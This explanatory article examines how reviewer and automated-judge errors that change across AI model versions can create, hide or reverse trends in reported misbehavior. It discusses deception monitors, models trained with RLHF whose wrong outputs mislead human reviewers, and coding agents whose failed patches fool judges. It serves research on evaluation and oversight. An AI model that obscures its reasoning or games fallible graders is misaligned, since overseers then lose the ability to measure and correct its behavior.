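# How reviewer error that changes across AI model versions and over time distorts misbehavior trends

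## What does a comparison of misbehavior rates assume about its reviewers?

AI developers check new models for misbehavior, such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks or taking unauthorized actions, and usually report what they find as a rate. Readers then compare the new model's rate with the old one's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5, compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, the reasoning model o3. An automated monitor checked a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

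The new model probably deceives people less. In one OpenAI test that invites deception by asking about images the testers had removed, the deception rate fell from 87% to 9%, and faulty labeling is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Most readers will take the drop from 4.8% to 2.1% to mean that the new model deceives people less than half as often, but those figures count flags, which depend on the monitor as well as the model. At such low rates, a modest change in how the monitor errs can change the total a lot.

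### From outputs to a rate

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI calculates misbehavior rates from ChatGPT conversations. The researchers sampled about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For each kind of misbehavior they tracked, 20 in the main study, GPT-5 Thinking applied a fixed set of grading instructions to the last response in each conversation. The share of these responses it flagged became the rate for that release. The researchers note that their grading procedures, though validated, "may be imperfect".

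A *reviewer* is a person or an AI model that labels outputs as misbehavior or not, following a *rubric*, which is the written definition and instructions for labeling. AI reviewers are called *automated judges*, and they now do much of the labeling because no team of people can read a million conversations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a deception test for models that use software tools, relied on a single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which labeled each run three times. Taking three votes from one model reduces the effect of its random errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

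More often, people check the automated judge. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests for deception in software work, two researchers labeled 100 responses by hand and used the results to support their choice of judge. Human error therefore matters even when a machine assigns every published label, because it affects which judge the evaluators pick and how good they believe it is.

### Two kinds of mistake

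Suppose a developer samples 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are real misbehavior, and its reviewers sort them like this:

| | Reviewers flag | Reviewers pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misbehavior | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The *true rate* (p) is the share of outputs that are misbehavior, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The *flag rate* (q) is the share that reviewers label as misbehavior, here 179 in 10,000, or 1.79%. *Sensitivity* (s), called recall in machine learning, is the share of real misbehavior that reviewers flag, here 80%. The *false-flag rate* (f) is the share of acceptable outputs that reviewers flag, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which is 99% here. The *discrimination index* (J), also known as Youden's index, is s minus f. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer,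 0 for a useless one and 0.79 here.

The developer sees only the bottom row. These are quite good reviewers, and still the flag rate is almost double the true rate, with 99 of the 179 flags landing on acceptable outputs. Misbehavior is so rare in this sample that a 1% error on everything else outweighs the real cases. The distortion can also run the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and also rejects 10% of right ones. Its flag rate comes out too high when fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong, and too low when more than a quarter are. (Their paper, like many on automated judges, counts a correct answer as the positive result. On that convention a false positive is a bad output that the judge let through, which in misbehavior detection is a miss.)

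Developers sometimes publish error estimates. OpenAI tested its deception monitor on an internal dataset and estimated a recall (sensitivity) of 84% and a precision of 81%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common misbehavior is in the dataset. The reviewers in the table have a precision of 45%, but with the same s and f, their precision would be 99% if half the outputs were misbehavior. Readers therefore can't infer the monitor's false-flag rate on ordinary traffic from its 81% precision on an internal dataset. The card also gives only one estimate for the monitor, but comparing o3 with gpt-5-thinking requires a separate estimate for each model.

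These error rates all assume that someone knows which 100 outputs are bad. The *reference label* is the one that evaluators treat as correct when they measure reviewer error, such as an expert's verdict or a test result. It can also be wrong. The two researchers who labeled responses for *SWE-DeceptionBench* initially agreed on 92% of responses in one type of scenario and 90% in another. When OpenAI had people check the automated grader it uses for factual errors, the people and the grader agreed on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) treats test results and similar outcomes as reference standards rather than ground truth, which seems safer. Measured sensitivity is only agreement with a reference, so flaws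 in the reference carry over into it.

### The same errors in both samples

A difference between two flag rates measures a difference between the models only if the reviewer's sensitivity and false-flag rate are the same in both samples. Li points out that people who compare versions with an automated judge rarely state this assumption. They use the same judge throughout and assume its error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues do state the assumption. Their method for correcting a judge's score requires that the chance of each verdict, given the true label, be the same in the data used to estimate the judge's errors and in the data under test. They justify this by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both.

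That justification looks too weak for comparisons between model versions, because sensitivity depends on the outputs as well as the reviewer. If a judge catches 95% of blatant lies and 40% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 81% when three quarters of the lies are blatant and 54% when one quarter are, even though the judge and prompt are the same. In the table's example, if the next version misbehaved just as often but reviewers caught 40 cases instead of 80, flags would drop from 179 to 139, and the developer could report a 22% improvement that never happened. Lee and colleagues do discuss relaxing their assumption so that a judge's errors may vary with features such as length or style.

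Li distinguishes two senses in which a judge's error can be constant across model versions. The judge might treat both versions alike on every task when their attempts have the same outcome, or its overall error rates might be equal for the two versions. Neither guarantees the other. If a new version succeeds on tasks where success is hard to recognize, the overall rates change even though the judge treats both versions alike on each task. Biases on particular tasks can also cancel out, leaving the overall rates equal. A comparison of two flag rates depends on the overall error rates being equal.

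Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades because they compare disease rates between groups using imperfect diagnoses. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines misclassification as *non-differential* when the chance of error is the same in both groups and *differential* when it is not. For AI models, the groups are versions or periods, and *differential error* is reviewer error whose rates differ between them. Constant error usually shrinks the measured difference between groups without reversing it, while differential error can increase or decrease the measured difference.

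*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulated vaccine studies in which diagnostic error biased the estimated odds ratio, the measure of the vaccine's effect. When the diagnosis produced no false positives and caught the same share of cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the estimate was off by 1 to 3%. When it caught 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the estimate was 9% too high. With those two figures swapped, it was 4% too low. Error that was the same in both groups could also cause a larger bias. A false-positive rate of 1% in both groups pulled the estimate toward "no effect" in every scenario, by 8 to 38%.

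An older example compares two periods, as a trend does. The nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis tracked deaths from puerperal sepsis, or childbed fever, by counting all deaths among the women, which missed no sepsis deaths but included some from other causes. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* estimates how far this could have distorted a fall of 8.0 percentage points between the two periods. The corrected figure ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0. It changed markedly only when the error differed by period, and Semmelweis left no evidence that it did.

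### What can make the errors differ

Three things can break the assumption: the outputs change, the rubric changes, or the reviewers change.

Misbehavior can become harder to recognize while staying just as frequent. OpenAI acknowledges that training may teach models to trick fallible graders when doing so earns a high reward. The monitor that produced the 4.8% and 2.1% figures read each model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, so its sensitivity depends on how openly the model reasons. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports both roughly half as many flags for the more severe misbehavior and a decline in monitorability. For GPT-5, a loss of sensitivity probably does not explain why the flags halved, because measurements that OpenAI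 added to the card in April 2026 found gpt-5-thinking's reasoning easier to monitor than o3's on average.

Harmless changes in writing style can also distort the comparison. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the instructions, and used a keyword rule to detect whether the agents told the user about the conflict. In a validation sample, the rule missed about a quarter of the disclosures. It could miss more from a version that worded its reports differently, which would make that version look less candid. Later versions disclosed more often, but the increase is as large as it looks only if the rule missed about the same share of disclosures from early and late versions.

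The effect of a rubric change is easy to isolate, because evaluators can score the same outputs twice. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, had one judge score 120 conversations for deception under different standards of evidence. The judge flagged about 20% of them when told to flag anything plausible, but fewer than 10% when told to flag only direct and unambiguous evidence. A developer that tightened its rubric this much between releases could report that deception had halved even if the model had not changed. Developers do revise their evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions that the company now tracks 11 categories of misalignment, up from 6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable.

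Reviewers also change. Human teams lose members and hire new ones, and the people who stay can become stricter, laxer or more accurate (*reviewer drift*). Developers replace automated judges with newer models. When Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge the same 120 conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20%, GPT-5.5 flagged 18% and Grok 4.3 flagged 5%.

More reassuring evidence comes from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which used alternative judges to re-grade stored runs from three models. The measured levels changed, sometimes a lot for judges that had agreed poorly with people, but the comparisons under test held under every judge. For example, agents with instructions to deceive still deceived more than agents without them. That difference is much larger than the usual one between one release and the next. Each judge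 also graded both sides of the comparison, so the result is evidence that the choice of judge mattered little there, but it would not reveal a blind spot that all the judges shared.

Even when reviewers make no errors, two other problems can make rates incomparable. The samples may differ in their users or tasks, and Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Partly for this reason, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw little evidence either way in GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehavior, according to OpenAI's card for that model.

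## How can a change in reviewer error create, hide or reverse a trend?

Every flag falls either on real misbehavior or on an acceptable output. Correct flags make up a share s·p of all outputs, and false flags make up f·(1 − p). The flag rate is the sum of the two:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Since J is s − f, this is the same as q = f + J·p. A model that never misbehaved would still have a flag rate of f, and each additional percentage point of real misbehavior adds J percentage points to the flag rate.

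To compare two versions, imagine that reviewers made errors on the new version's outputs at the same rates as on the old version's. Only the amount of misbehavior would differ, so the flag rate would change by J_old·(p_new − p_old). Now put in the error rates that reviewers really have on the new version. Flags on misbehavior change by (s_new − s_old)·p_new, and flags on acceptable outputs change by (f_new − f_old)·(1 − p_new). Altogether:

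q_new − q_old = J_old·(p_new − p_old) + (s_new − s_old)·p_new + (f_new − f_old)·(1 − p_new)

The term with J_old is the real change, somewhat reduced. The rest is bias from differential error, which can be positive or negative. Li uses the same decomposition to compare successive versions of coding agents. In that comparison, a positive result means success rather than misbehavior, but the algebra is the same.

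### Constant error and its comforts

If s and f stay the same, the bias disappears and the measured difference is J times the true difference. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 0.2%, J is 0.798, so a true rise of one point is measured as a rise of about 0.8 points.

Epidemiologists knew this formula by the 1950s. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson found it somewhat reassuring in their 1968 paper, *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*. Classification errors could make a difference between two groups look smaller than it was, but never larger, and the group with more disease would still have the higher measured rate as long as each error rate was below 50%. An investigator who knew nothing else about the errors could therefore trust the direction of the difference. But the formula assumes that both groups have the same error rates, as the paper states at the outset.

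Irwin Bross wrote about such errors in 1954, in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables*. One of his examples was a large mental health survey that can't afford a psychiatric diagnosis for every respondent, so it sorts people by their score on a questionnaire and counts some healthy people as ill and some ill people as healthy. Li credits the decomposition above to Bross and to a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues on estimates of relative risk. By then there were good reasons to doubt that error rates were equal in practice. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, had noted that the error rates of medical screening tests followed no simple model and violated the usual assumptions.

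Examining one group more closely than another can create unequal error. IARC's *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives the example of firefighters, who probably get more medical screening than the general population. Studies could therefore find more prostate cancer among firefighters even if firefighters didn't have more of it. Evaluators who examine a new model more closely than they examined its predecessor would produce the same kind of bias.

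### Three misleading trends

Suppose reviewers label 100,000 outputs from each version. On the old version, 1% of outputs contain misbehavior, sensitivity is 80% and the false-flag rate is 0.2%. The other rows show what reviewers would report for three possible new versions.

| | Real misbehavior | Caught | False flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,000 | 800 | 198 | 0.998% |
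| Sensitivity falls to 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 198 | 0.598% |
| False-flag rate rises to 0.6% | 1,000 | 800 | 594 | 1.394% |
| Misbehavior rises to 1.5%, sensitivity falls to 40% | 1,500 | 600 | 197 | 0.797% |

When only sensitivity falls, the flag rate drops by 40%, although the model misbehaves as often as before. Reviewers flag 598 outputs in this case. They would have flagged 599 if the model had halved its misbehavior and their error rates had stayed the same, so nobody could tell from the flag rate alone whether the model had improved.

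When only the false-flag rate rises, from 0.2% to 0.6%, the flag rate goes up by 40%, again with no change in the model.

The last row is the most worrying, because the model misbehaves 50% more often but its flag rate falls by 20%. In the decomposition, the real increase adds 0.399 points and the lost sensitivity subtracts 0.6. A trend reverses whenever the bias is in the opposite direction to the real change and is larger than J_old times that change, so small real changes are the easiest to reverse. Successive versions of a model often misbehave at similar rates, and then most of the measured difference between them may be bias.

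Confirming that the old version's rate was right would not help much. In the table it is almost exactly right, with 998 flags for 1,000 real cases, because the 198 false flags nearly offset the 200 misses. That balance is a coincidence and disappears as soon as one kind of error changes. Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's flag rate doesn't remove the bias. Li shows that this correction divides the bias by J_old, which makes it larger.

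Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data. Two AI judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (J = 0.38 and 0.53) than for Gemma (J = 0.09 and 0.18).

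The judges did better on math, where Gemma was really ahead by 0.3 points. They still put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero, so nearly all of the measured gap must come from the judges' errors. The estimated differences in J between the two models were small enough to be due to chance, so checking J alone would have given no clear warning. J can miss changes in strictness. If reviewers become stricter and both s and f rise by two points, the flag rate also rises by two points, but J stays the same.

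The judges were mediocre and graded correctness, and the models were from different developers rather than successive versions of one model. Good reviewers leave less room for reversals because two error rates close to zero can't differ by much.

As Li shows, a trend can reverse even when the judge's error rates on each task are the same for both versions. Suppose a new version stops misbehaving on 50 tasks where misbehavior is easy to recognize (a J of 0.9) and starts misbehaving on 60 tasks where it is hard to recognize (a J of 0.5). The new version misbehaves on 10 more tasks than the old one, but it appears to have improved because flags fall by 45 on the easy tasks and rise by only 30 on the hard ones. A judge's average accuracy across the benchmark is a poor guide to whether the comparison is right, because only the tasks on which the versions behave differently affect it.

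### Why false flags matter most when misbehavior is rare

In the table, a 0.4-point increase in the false-flag rate changed the flag rate by about as much as a 40-point drop in sensitivity. Sensitivity applies only to misbehavior, which is 1% of outputs, while the false-flag rate applies to the other 99%. A one-point change in the false-flag rate therefore has 99 times the effect on the flag rate of a one-point change in sensitivity. If half of all outputs were misbehavior, the two effects would be equal.

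An increase in the false-flag rate distorts the trend more when misbehavior is rarer. With sensitivity at 80%, an increase from 0.2% to 0.6% raises the flag rate by 4% when one output in ten is misbehavior, by 40% when one in a hundred is, and by 143% when one in a thousand is. Goldberg, using realistic error levels from medical screening, likewise found that most of the bias in comparing two proportions came from false positives, particularly from the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates.

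A drop in false flags can create only a limited false decline, because their number can't fall below zero. They make up a fifth of the old version's flags in the table, so removing them all would lower the flag rate by only 20%. A false decline much larger than that would require a loss of sensitivity.

US statistics on maternal deaths contain a false rise of this kind. Death certificates used to miss many maternal deaths, so between 2003 and 2017 the states added a checkbox for whether a woman who died was pregnant or had recently been pregnant. Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, compared death rates just before and just after each state added it. They estimated that the checkbox added an average of 9.6 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. After accounting for this, they found no significant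 change in the national rate from 1999 to 2017. A later study that didn't rely on the checkbox found rates of 10.2 per 100,000 in 1999–2002 and 10.4 in 2018–2021, according to HealthDay's *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox*. On that measure, deaths from direct obstetric causes fell from 7.05 to 5.82.

The checkbox picked up real maternal deaths that the old certificates missed, so some of the rise came from better detection, but it also created false flags. Rossen and colleagues cite a review of 147 deaths in Texas that found no evidence of pregnancy within 42 days of death in about half of those coded as obstetric. They also tested the effect of mistaken ticks on 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of women's death certificates. Even with the same error rate at every age, mistaken ticks would inflate the figures most for older women, because more of them die of other causes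 and any of their certificates could be ticked by mistake. Among women aged 40 and over, the recorded number of maternal deaths was more than 14 times as high with the checkbox as without it.

### How far would sensitivity have to fall?

If false flags are few enough to ignore, the flag rate is just s·p, and dividing the new rate by the old one gives a simple rule:

q_new / q_old = (p_new / p_old) × (s_new / s_old)

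The flag rate stays level if misbehavior rises and sensitivity falls by the same factor. For example, a drop in sensitivity from 80% to about 53% would hide a 50% increase in misbehavior, and a drop from 80% to 40% would hide a doubling.

The rule also shows how much sensitivity a monitor would have to lose to explain away a reported improvement. With OpenAI's deception monitor, gpt-5-thinking's flag rate (2.1%) was 44% of o3's (4.8%). If the two models were equally deceptive, the monitor's sensitivity would have to have fallen to 44% of its earlier level. Starting from OpenAI's estimate of 84%, it would have fallen to about 37%. Such a large drop seems unlikely, because gpt-5-thinking's reasoning is, on average, easier to monitor. A smaller loss would still have exaggerated the improvement. If sensitivity had fallen from 84% to 63%, actual deception would have fallen by 42%, rather than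 the 56% that the flag rates suggest.

This is only a rough calculation, because the monitor's false-flag rate on ordinary traffic is unknown. False flags that stay constant dampen any relative change, real or not. In the table, halving sensitivity lowered the flag rate by 40% instead of 50% because the 198 false flags remained. An exact version of the rule subtracts f from each flag rate and uses J in place of s:

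(q_new − f_new) / (q_old − f_old) = (p_new / p_old) × (J_new / J_old)

### Why high overall accuracy is no protection

The reviewers in the table label 99.6% of the old version's outputs correctly and at least 98.9% in every other row, including the one where the trend reverses. When misbehavior is rare, accuracy depends mostly on how often reviewers pass acceptable outputs, so reviewers who never flagged anything would still be 99% accurate on the old version.

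Researchers often report F1 instead, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. F1 leaves out the acceptable outputs that reviewers correctly pass, so it isn't inflated in the same way. But a single F1 for a whole dataset can still hide large differences in error rates within it. For example, in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using six prompt conditions, and had an automated pipeline flag answers that made unsupported claims about them. The pipeline's F1 was 0.916 in a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-flag rate was 2.6% under one prompt condition and 33.3% under another.

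Those two extremes are based on very few answers (1 false flag among 38 acceptable answers, and 7 among 21). The differences across the six conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.105), so the pipeline's false-flag rate may have been the same under all of them.

Crayton's paired audit, which compared the pipeline's labels with reference labels on 300 matched combinations of model and question, is better evidence. Under the pipeline's labels, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often when the follow-up prompt expressed confidence in their knowledge than when it neutrally asked them to reconsider. Under the reference labels, the difference was only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval of −3.2 to 7.8, so there may have been no effect. The pipeline had overstated the difference by 7.0 points, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons changed less.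 One difference shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the other stayed at about 16 points.

Crayton compared prompts, not model versions. The same algebra applies to model versions, but the size of the distortion may differ. Li's study of coding agents is more direct evidence that a judge's errors differ between versions. Crayton's reference labels also came from an AI rater, and no human checked them. A second AI rater produced the same 2.3-point figure, which makes it somewhat more credible, but the two raters could make the same mistakes.

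Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make the problem worse. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) show in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that majority voting among independent runs raises a judge's accuracy on the kinds of output it usually gets right and lowers it on the kinds it usually gets wrong. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of catching each blatant lie and a 40% chance of catching each subtle one. With three votes, the chances are about 90% and 35%. If the old version told only blatant lies and the new one told only subtle lies at the same rate, voting would increase the table's false decline from 40% to about 61%. This assumes that the false flags were also random and that voting removed nearly all of them.

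## Do reviewers miss more when the model is newer and more capable?

Reviewers probably do miss more when the model is newer and more capable, based on the evidence so far. In several studies, they missed a larger share of errors when the errors came from stronger models, or from a model trained for human approval. But nearly all of these studies measured correctness rather than deception, and one common way of using a judge makes better models look worse than they are.

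### Why the remaining failures should be subtler

Developers learn about much of their models' misbehavior from reviewers, then train against what they learn. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 95% of blatant cases and 40% of subtle ones. If a model produces 800 blatant and 200 subtle bad outputs, they flag 840. If training then removes four fifths of the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones, the next version will produce 360 bad outputs, and reviewers will flag 232. Misbehavior has fallen by 64%, but flags have fallen by 72% because reviewers' sensitivity has dropped from 84% to 64%.

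Training can also turn blatant failures into subtle ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, usually through a *reward model* that imitates their ratings, so it also rewards bad behavior that looks good. If half of the 640 blatant cases in the example became subtle instead of disappearing, the new version would produce 680 bad outputs and reviewers would flag 360. Flags would fall by 57%, but misbehavior would fall by only 32%.

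Greater capability could also make misbehavior harder to notice, even without pressure from reviewers. People and automated judges often notice a bad output because of an incidental slip, such as a contradiction or an obviously invented source, and better models make fewer of them.

All of this assumes that reviewers find subtle failures harder to catch. That is nearly true by definition, but the size of the difference has to be measured. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine learning papers and had AI systems review them. Almost every system caught more errors, on average, as the errors became more blatant. Three of the stronger systems still caught 57 to 73% of the subtle ones.

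### People reviewing a model trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known human experiment. It tested two small models. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading benchmark, picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The other wrote programs for the APPS coding benchmark. People judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For APPS, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The reference labels came from readers without a time limit for QuALITY and from the benchmark's full set of tests for APPS.

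RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved wrong outputs much more often:

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% given in the paper's abstract for the first and last rows are in percentage points. In relative terms, approvals of wrong outputs rose by about 60% in both rows. If those wrong outputs had been misbehavior, people would have flagged 41% fewer cases in the first row, 44% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third, with no change in how often the model misbehaved.

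These rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. The reviewers didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both versions' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

RLHF changed how the wrong outputs looked. Before it, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Wrong programs from the original coding model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while those from the trained model could pass every test the reviewer tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on tests. The training reward explains a lot of this, because it rewarded the coding model for passing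 the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for what a hurried reviewer would check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, later reported serious problems in the code. During training on QuALITY, the software cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only reward answers for sounding right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. On APPS, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

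Chandna and colleagues re-ran the QuALITY training with the general reward model, using a newer base model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy stagnated. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So the original result was fragile, and the shortened passages may not be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They point out that such truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates the situation of people who have no time to check a long source.

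The critics seem right that this wasn't ordinary RLHF, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often normal training makes errors harder to see. But the critics didn't repeat the human study, and its measurements still matter for anyone comparing versions. The same people, under the same rules, caught a much smaller share of wrong answers from one version of a model than from another. A developer with a similar bug in its own training would see the same drop in flagged answers and could easily mistake it for progress.

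### Stronger models, more coherent mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of capability directly. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then each model judged all the models' solutions without seeing the correct answers. To keep the comparison fair, the study measured how often judges rejected wrong solutions using only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

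Judges caught a much smaller share of the stronger models' mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. The stronger models' solutions also contained fewer surface errors such as self-contradictions. In the cases the researchers examined closely, a strong model overlooked something early and then reasoned consistently from there, so the solution was wrong but well organized.

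Models that were good at solving problems were generally better judges, but GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the solutions came from stronger models, where a better judge was most needed. All these models are now old, and the gap between an 8-billion-parameter model and a much better 32-billion-parameter one from another company is wider than the usual gap between releases.

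### Thirty-five coding agents and three judges

Li studied more recent models and included comparisons between actual releases. The main dataset is 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that grades each proposed fix, or patch, by running the project's tests. All used the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, mostly with different models. They solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues in Li's sample.

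Three automated judges then assessed each agent's patches for 250 issues. They read the issue and the patch but couldn't run the code or see the test results. Li had planned to use a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but an outage cut its work short. A failed patch stands in for misbehavior, so a judge that accepts one has missed it.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Range across agents | Successful patches rejected, median agent | Correlation of misses with agent's success rate |
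|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 |

Even GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three judges, accepted 40% of the median agent's failed patches. Acceptance rates differ even more between agents, but the raw rates could be misleading because strong and weak agents fail on different issues. For the correlations in the last column, Li therefore compared how often a judge accepted an agent's failed patches with how often it accepted other agents' failed patches for the same issue, and averaged the differences. On this measure, agents that solved more issues tended to have more of their failed patches accepted, with a mean rank correlation of 0.82. The gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents was 21 to 26 percentage points.

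The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, so their false-flag rate fell. But their miss rate rose faster than their false-flag rate fell, so their overall ability to tell good patches from bad ones, measured by J, declined as agents improved (mean correlation −0.75). When Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among patches for the same issue with the same test result, none of 200 simulations produced correlations that strong.

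After seeing these results, Li ran a follow-up on eight submissions that used a different agent program, OpenHands. The mean correlation between success rate and misses was 0.94, and the gap between the top four and bottom four was 18 to 28 points. With eight submissions, a correlation that large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. The finding therefore doesn't depend on mini-SWE-agent, though it may still depend on the 250 issues and three judges, which both studies used.

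It is unclear what made the stronger agents' failures more convincing, but the agents' confident summaries of their work do not seem to be the reason. The main study had hidden these summaries. When Li added them at random for 21 agents and 100 issues, the three judges' acceptance of failed patches changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, none of which was distinguishable from zero. Something in the code itself must have been mostly responsible for misleading the judges.

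Another idea is that judges accept near misses, which should be more common on tasks that other agents solved. Data from AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing attempts with expert labels, suggested this. Its judges accepted 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23 to 26% on tasks that at least one had. Li predicted the same for coding but found the opposite. A judge was 38 to 48 percentage points less likely to accept a failed patch for an issue that all the other agents had solved than for one that none had. How hard a failure is to spot therefore depends on more than how close the attempt came to succeeding.

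The capability finding has weaker support on AgentRewardBench. All 15 evaluators accepted failures by the strongest of the four agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. All 15 accepted failures by the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. But four agents are too few for the correlation to reach statistical significance, and only 5 of the 14 AI evaluators showed detectable differences in error after correction for multiple tests.

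The coding results also have three limits. First, the data are observational, so the cause could be something that tends to accompany capability, such as a style of writing code. Second, the tests sometimes fail good patches. GPT-5.5 examined 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, comparing them with the project maintainers' own fix, and disputed the test result for 23.4% of them. It disputed results about equally often for strong and weak agents; a higher rate for strong agents would have been a serious problem. Third, no human has yet reviewed the patches. Li has prepared 489 of them for two reviewers, and until they report, an AI model is the only check on the tests.

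### Did new versions get credit they hadn't earned?

Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive releases. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight changed something else, such as reasoning effort or the agent program. In the tests, nine of the new versions were detectably better, and the other eleven comparisons were inconclusive. Three judges assessed each pair, giving 60 comparisons in which a judge's conclusion could differ from that of the tests.

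The judge's verdict differed from the test result in 11 cases. In three, the judge missed an improvement that the tests had detected, and in eight, the judge reported an improvement where the tests were inconclusive. For one change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort configuration, the tests showed a difference of −0.4 points, with a confidence interval from −5.2 to 4.4. GPT-5 mini's estimate was +8.0 and GPT-6 Sol's was +9.6, and both intervals excluded zero. All three judges also estimated an improvement of 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5, while the tests showed an improvement of 4.0 points with a confidence interval that included zero.

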